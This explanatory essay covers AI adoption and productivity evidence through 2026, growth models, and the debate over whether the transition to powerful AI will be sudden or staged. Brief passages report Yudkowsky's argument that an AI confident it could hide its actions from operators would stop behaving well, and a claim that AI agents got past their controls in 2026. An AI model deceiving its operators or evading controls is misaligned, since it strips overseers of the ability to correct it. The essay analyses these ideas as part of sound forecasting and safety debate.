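New firms can skip much of this by organising themselves around AI from the start. If they have 1 per cent of a market and their share doubles every two years, they pass half of it after about 11 years, or in less than six if it doubles every year. Both are much faster than the forty years electricity took, though not sudden.

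Another weakness of the comparison with electricity is that early diffusion would look much the same whether the later stages took five years or thirty. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is a normal technology.

### What firms had done by autumn 2026

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. In November 2025 Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the answers to estimate that the share, weighted by employment, had slipped to 11 per cent. The bureau has since asked about AI in any business function, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that use on this broader measure had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Half of firms will use AI in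 almost five more years if the rise continues in a straight line, or in a little over three if it follows an S-curve with the same starting pace.

Surveys differ widely on how much businesses use AI. Mint notes that employees asked about their own use may answer more positively than managers asked about the business, and that respondents may interpret the Census wording narrowly. Surveys of enthusiastic groups give higher figures still. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses used AI in August 2026, up from 56 per cent two years earlier. Yet only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Most users relied on ordinary chatbots, and just 18 per cent used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

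Larger firms are further along with agents but report little extra profit. In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This could mean the agents don't yet save money, or that firms are still paying for the reorganisation that comes before the savings.

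The broadest survey, reported in @IT's Japanese news article *AIで生産性は上がらない?* (2026), covered executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29 per cent. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent from 2026 to 2028, though 60 per cent expected no effect at their own firm. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of the improvement in agents in 2026.

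### Much more code, slightly more software

The effects should appear first in programming, because the tools are good and regulation is light. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when developers were less likely to be using AI already. They measured output at successive stages, from lines of code to releases (finished versions ready for users).

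| Output per developer, after adopting all three kinds of tool | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The three kinds of tool are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. Developers were publishing more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to discover them.

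The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where Narayanan expects much of the change. It also counts each release once, whether it contains two new features or twenty, so the 30 per cent may understate how much more software reaches users. But neither gap explains why total use of new apps has stayed flat.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) explains the pattern by dividing software engineering into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. AI mainly speeds up the second layer, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, making that third instant would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models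 alone will not remove the other two layers.

That last step is less certain than the rest. Agents already run tests and review code, and Demirer and colleagues find signs that agents, unlike autocomplete, help at later stages too. But when developers used more of the tools, releases rose less relative to commits. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, so releases rose by just over a quarter as much as commits. With all three tools, they rose by a sixth as much. If agents had been removing the human bottleneck, that proportion should have grown.

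### Jobs and revenue

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some threshold of ability. Every company they examined that blamed AI for job cuts was under financial pressure. Narayanan adds that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. However, the 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, so this example is weak support for either side.

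The main evidence against this reassuring picture comes from young workers' employment. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement of workers overall. Critics point out that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and that higher interest rates then hit the same jobs. Using Danish records, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours, but their data cover an earlier period, when the tools were weaker.

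If firms respond to AI by hiring less, we would expect a gap among the young. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces only half of them, its workforce shrinks by 5 per cent without any layoffs, and people looking for a first job are hurt most. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. This doesn't prove that AI caused the 19 per cent gap, but steady overall employment doesn't rule it out.

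AI companies' revenue is the best evidence for fast change. In late 2025 JPMorgan Chase estimated that the industry earned about $50 billion a year and would need about $650 billion a year to justify its spending up to 2030, according to Mint. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow from there by about 52 per cent a year to reach $650 billion by the end of 2030, far less than its recent rate.

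That $100 billion is still less than 0.1 per cent of world output, but if it tripled every year, it would reach $8.1 trillion in four years, or about 7 per cent of today's world output. Revenue also doesn't measure what customers gain. A firm may buy agents for an experiment that fails, or save ten times what it spends.

### Why growth models disagree

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years by multiplying two numbers:

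productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saved on them

For the first, he combined an estimate that AI could help with about 20 per cent of the work in the US economy with another that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of that work within ten years, which gives 4.6 per cent. For the second, he used early experiments, which suggested that AI saved 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a gain of 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

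Both numbers are based on chatbots from about 2023. If firms used AI for all of the 20 per cent and the saving doubled, the gain would be 5.7 per cent, or roughly half a percentage point a year. Many governments would welcome that, but it would fall far short of an industrial revolution.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. Firms can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine eventually adds less output. If AI could replace workers, firms could build both. Suppose an AI worker costs $10,000 to build and earns $20,000 a year after running costs. Reinvesting half of the earnings pays for another AI worker every year, so their number doubles annually. More AI workers would also produce more inventions, which would make all of them more productive.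 Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, simulates a similar loop in which investment in compute automates more tasks and the extra output funds more investment.

The disagreement depends on whether some essential work remains that only people can do. We can see why from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, people need the inputs in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software. If both matter equally, this gives

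output = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI work and H the amount of human work. The table keeps H at 1 and increases A.

| AI work | Output at elasticity 0.25 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output if AI and people are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 32 | 500 |

At an elasticity of 0.25, output never rises by more than 26 per cent, however much AI work there is. But if AI also learns to do the human part, H can grow along with A, and multiplying both by ten multiplies output by ten, whatever the elasticity. This is why GATE can produce explosive growth even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another: in the model, AI eventually takes over all of them. Acemoglu assumes that people keep doing nearly all tasks for at least ten years.

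So far the economy looks more like Acemoglu's estimate. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US economic growth had been average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Executives reported a gain of 0.29 per cent over three years, which is also close to the 0.2 per cent that Acemoglu's estimate implies for a three-year period. But the executives forecast 1.4 per cent for the next three years, seven times what his estimate implies. The two measures differ, since sales per employee can rise without any gain in overall efficiency, but if the executives are even half right, his estimate was too low.

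None of this refutes the models of explosive growth, which also predict little growth until AI can do almost every task. Suppose AI automates another 1 per cent of all tasks each year at no cost, every task is essential, and people move at once to the tasks that remain. The first year adds 1 per cent to output, going from 50 to 51 per cent of tasks adds 2 per cent, going from 90 to 91 adds 11 per cent, and going from 98 to 99 doubles output. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if AI took over the last few tasks, though it suggests that AI is far from doing so.

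### Why some sectors will wait

The cost of an error can keep two sectors years apart even if they use the same model. An employer gains from letting AI work unchecked when

money saved per task > extra errors per task × cost of an error

Suppose AI saves $50 a task, makes 1 per cent more errors than a person, and halves that figure every year.

| Task | Cost of an error | Highest acceptable rate of extra errors | Wait |
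|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | $1,000 | 5% | none |
| Tax return | $20,000 | 0.25% | 2 years |
| Medical diagnosis | $5 million | 0.001% | 10 years |

The figures are invented, but they show how steady improvement can produce very different dates. The rate may fall more slowly than in this example. Narayanan's team found that agents' reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose sharply. He thinks that for now an agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated and trusted with high stakes, but not all three.

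Regulation and liability add delays that better models do not remove. Many rules require a licensed person to prescribe a drug or approve a bridge, and Narayanan accepts that these rules often exist for good reasons. Even where the law permits an AI to decide, a hospital may keep a doctor in charge because patients and insurers want somebody to hold responsible. The delay would be shorter if AI companies accepted liability, as a carmaker might for a self-driving car, but they would need good evidence about how often their systems fail.

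AI is slower to change some mental work because that work is tied to physical work. A building engineer has to inspect the site, and a nurse makes many decisions with a patient in front of her. Goldman Sachs found that small businesses selling services had integrated AI more fully than those selling products. Software and marketing are therefore likely to change years before medicine or construction, although the world could become AI-centred before the slowest sector changes.

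AI could also come to do most of the work in a sector without any workers losing their jobs. Narayanan points out that AI makes lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for lawyers. If legal work tripled and lawyers kept doing as much as before, AI would be doing the other two thirds.

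## Will the transition be one event or many stages?

If AI came to do two thirds of all legal work in this way, nobody could name the day it happened. Yet many people picture the arrival of powerful AI as a single event after which the world is different. They assume both that a system far more capable than any before it will appear suddenly and that the change will come too fast for anyone to react.

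Progress can be too fast even without sudden jumps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length alone. According to AI Impacts' summary, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson set clearer end points. He measured the time from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of mental tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of them. He expected this to take about three years, with AI well beyond human ability within another year, but he gave roughly a one in ten chance that it would take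 less than three months and a one in five chance that it would take more than ten years.

### The case for a sudden change

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky that change would be gradual. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up Hanson's side. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question at length, and most of Yudkowsky's case relies on thresholds.

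The first nuclear reactor and the Wright brothers' Flyer were both developed in small steps, but their effects arrived suddenly. The reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, needed a critical amount of material to sustain a chain reaction. An hour before it reached that point, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew 80 per cent slower.

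Yudkowsky thinks AI has thresholds of this kind. A system that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave, because they would catch it. A slightly better system that was sure it could hide everything would no longer have that reason. The operators might take the weaker system's good behaviour as a sign that their methods worked.

His main historical example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what he calls our "brain tech", but far less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world. Few genetic changes separate us from our common ancestor, and those changes opened up metalworking, chemistry and nuclear physics all at once. A small improvement to an AI design might likewise open up many new abilities at once.

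Bostrom adds that a slow learner and Einstein, whom we think of as far apart, are close together on a scale of intelligence that includes mice. An AI that improved steadily could therefore stay below every human for years and then quickly pass them all. Chess is a counterexample, since machines took thirty years to go from beating an amateur in a tournament, which Mac Hack did in 1967, to beating the world champion. In research mathematics, however, models went from solving almost none of the hardest FrontierMath problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months.

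### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI. The weaker version would already transform the economy and warfare, and the strongest systems would therefore arrive in a world that had been changing rapidly for years.

He thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because evolution was not selecting for skill at science or technology, which is why chimpanzees are bad at science. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model more useful than the last, and abilities that people deliberately optimise tend to improve more smoothly.

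Yudkowsky answers that this shows AI might develop differently from human intelligence, not that it will. He argues that a precursor with 95 per cent of the right ideas can have almost no effect. He suggests, for example, that no earlier company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He also expects laws and institutions to blunt the effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for instance, would save little time, because trials and approval take far longer than the design.

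Events since 2021 favour Christiano on the early steps. Each generation of language models has found paying customers, and general indexes of AI ability have risen fairly steadily. AI agents also got past their controls in 2026 without causing a catastrophe, so milder losses of control have come before any catastrophic one. But the companies paused for only days or weeks and then carried on, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. Steady progress so far also doesn't refute his claim, which is about what happens beyond a threshold that AI may not have reached.

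### A test based on economic growth

Christiano proposed a test to make the dispute more precise. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| About 23 years (today's rate) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
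| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Growth of 19 per cent a year is about twice the pace of China's long boom, and it would have to happen across the whole world. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even Christiano's gradual version is much faster than any mainstream view. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5 per cent until an AI kills everyone, so he thinks the four-year doubling will never happen.

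The test can also give a misleading answer about jumps. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI can develop gradually and still have little effect on total output until near the end. Suppose that AI produces 0.1 per cent of world output and that its part triples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. If output starts at 100, the later years look like this:

| Year | AI's part | Everything else | Growth in total output |
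|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 109 | 5% |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 8% |
| 5 | 24 | 116 | 16% |
| 6 | 73 | 119 | 37% |
| 7 | 219 | 123 | 78% |
| 8 | 656 | 127 | 129% |

AI's part of the economy triples every year, but growth in the whole economy goes from nearly normal to 78 per cent in four years. By Christiano's test this takeoff is just barely slow, because the economy finishes a four-year doubling about two months before it starts its first one-year doubling. If AI's part quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would be fast, though progress would be just as smooth.

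In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using output as a metric at all. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. This could come when somebody deploys a hostile system, or years earlier, when a weaker system or a bad decision sets events on a course that nobody can change. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but after different delays. A product has to spread through thousands of firms before it affects world output, while a hostile AI only has to overcome its opposition.

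Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but the industrial revolution had not begun and world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A commenter objected that growth was already high by historical standards in 1700. Kokotajlo replied that he chose 1700 because growth first looked unusual then, and that other societies had already lost their chance to change the outcome.

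One precedent is weak evidence, particularly since colonial conquest took centuries. The slow adoption of AI by firms gives his objection more support. Christiano was not persuaded, because he expects companies to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies, in time to speed up growth before better systems replace them. If firms do need years to reorganise around AI, a rise in economic output will be a late sign of the transition.

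### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, searched the history of technology for jumps. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, somebody reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the advance came 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke with it.

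The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump of at least ten years, and 12 (32 per cent) contained one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the jumps in this second group. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it regards its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

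*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how some of the ten came about. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs, which used a new source of energy, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete for the transatlantic record until they could fly 1,600 miles. When they reached that range, many small gains in speed became one large jump in the record. Yudkowsky expects the same mechanism in AI.

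A jump on one measure may matter little in practice. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. In the same year, the first transatlantic telegraph carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, while a ship took over a week. But at that rate, a ship would have been quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

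The history of AI provides little evidence of large jumps. AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 that equalled ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. It also found no such jump in image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the modern boom in AI. However, the earlier trend used for that comparison covered only two years.

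The low count offers limited reassurance, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of earlier progress and AI already progresses quickly. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, ten years at the recent rate is 150 points, while only about 41 points separate GPT-4 from GPT-6 Astra. AI could go from its present level to far beyond human ability without a jump that AI Impacts would have counted. Even a jump of one year's progress would disrupt most plans, and the study did not look for jumps that small.

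### Stages in different fields

Chess shows that a smooth trend can contain several turning points. Until the 1990s the best people beat the best machines. For some years after Kasparov's defeat in 1997, a person working with a computer could beat either alone. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open tournament in which grandmasters also used computers. As chess programs improved further, people had less to add, and today a person who overrules the program usually makes its play worse.

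Some writers call the middle stage a "cyborg period". Programming seems to be in one now. Mathematics may be nearing the end of its own, because although a mathematician guided Claude to the Riemann proof, OpenAI's agents seem to have found the fluid-flow proof with far less human help. Because AI's abilities are uneven, other fields will enter and leave this period years apart, and some may never reach its end. If programmers became unnecessary but managers did not, it would be hard to say whether the transition had happened.

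The order may matter as much as the dates. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible paths:

- In a "silent" intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, so today's institutions have to deal with it.
- In a turbocharged economy, AI workers spread through many industries first. Governments gain experience with them, but may also face mass unemployment and a few extremely rich owners.
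- On a path where "epistemics" (how people find and judge information) changes first, AI becomes part of how people learn, decide and cooperate. This could help them to handle later dangers or make them easier to manipulate.

Forethought thinks people pay too much attention to the silent path, partly because it is the easiest to imagine. It argues that large jumps are rare and that existing systems already seem close to being able to change a lot. Events in 2026 have strengthened that argument, as AI has become a subject of summits and millions of people use it at work. But the silent path is still possible, because output and total employment have hardly changed. Forethought also thinks people could influence the order of the stages, for example by spending more on AI that helps rivals negotiate.

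Google DeepMind's 2026 report starts where most forecasts end, at AI that matches a median person on most mental tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence:

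- More compute, larger models and more data.
- New kinds of algorithm, which are very hard to predict.
- Large groups of AGI agents that divide up work as companies and markets do.
- AI that improves AI.

Several of these could happen together. The route through groups matters most for the question of stages. Even if AI matched one competent person and then stopped improving, companies could run millions of copies, and a large enough group might outperform any human organisation. Genewein and colleagues therefore doubt that progress would stop exactly at human level. With low confidence, they expect it either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. They can't exclude a rapid explosion.

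Falling prices create further stages, because a rich company, an ordinary university and a student would each be able to afford the same ability at a different date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and OpenAI's fluid-flow proof, which reportedly cost $15 million, would cost about $15,000 in five.

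### Losing influence without a turning point

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a staged path that ends badly without any AI system having to rebel or seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more of this work, those in charge have less reason to care what ordinary people want.

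Each step may look sensible, because a firm that keeps human managers loses business to one that replaces them with AI. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages can ignore a general strike, much as some oil-rich governments need little from their citizens. The changes can also reinforce one another, for instance if companies use their profits to influence laws and AI-written media make people more willing to accept the result.

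People would still have votes and property rights, and they might use AI to defend them. The argument depends on those rights losing force once nobody needs human labour, which is plausible but has no close precedent. Employment figures for 2026 show little sign that demand for human labour is disappearing. But if Kulveit and his colleagues are right, waiting for a dramatic event before responding would be a mistake.

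A slow rise in danger can also make developers less careful. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares AI with the first atomic bomb test and the particle collider at CERN. The test and the collider each had a clear moment of possible danger, and scientists checked beforehand whether they might cause a catastrophe. When danger grows a little with each new model, researchers may keep building models without stopping to check where this could lead.

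### Why it might still feel like one event

Someone who expects a single event can accept most of this and reply that the stages will be too short to matter. Suppose there are five stages, the first takes two years, and AI's contribution to AI research makes each later stage half as long as the one before. All five would take less than four years, and the last three would take only ten and a half months. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. A legislature that took as long and started at the beginning of the first stage would finish during the third. If it started a year later, it would finish after the fifth.

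Much of the progress may also happen in unreleased models, like those behind METR's findings at Anthropic. Suppose a company improves its models smoothly by 30 index points a year but releases nothing for six months. Its staff see steady progress, while customers and governments see a 15-point jump on the day of release, as much as the whole industry recently gained in a year.

The best argument for the single-event view is that people can permanently lose control of AI at one moment, even if its abilities grow gradually. On this view, they could describe every stage of AI's development correctly and still miss the decision that caused them to lose control. Genewein and colleagues add that we might not recognise a superintelligence at first if we gave it only everyday tasks.

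### What would tell the two views apart

Some observations would favour one view over the other:

| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| World output grows by 9% a year for eight years, before any two-year doubling | Stages, as Christiano expects |
| AI does nearly all the research at a leading company while world output still grows by 3% | A sudden change, or at least a late effect on output |
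| A model gains a year's progress over one its developer finished a month earlier, on several independent tests | A jump in ability |
| Rival companies keep matching the leader within a few months | Stages, because no single system decides the outcome |
| Law, medicine and management pass to AI several years apart | Stages |

Today's ordinary growth is not evidence for either side, because Yudkowsky expects it to last until the end and Christiano expects it to last until AI is considerably more powerful than it is now.

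A point of no return is harder to observe, but one rough check is whether people can still switch the systems off and how much they would lose by doing so. OpenAI managed to suspend its most advanced training in September 2026, but going without AI altogether would already be a significant loss. Many of the company's researchers said they would rather lose part of their team than their AI agents.
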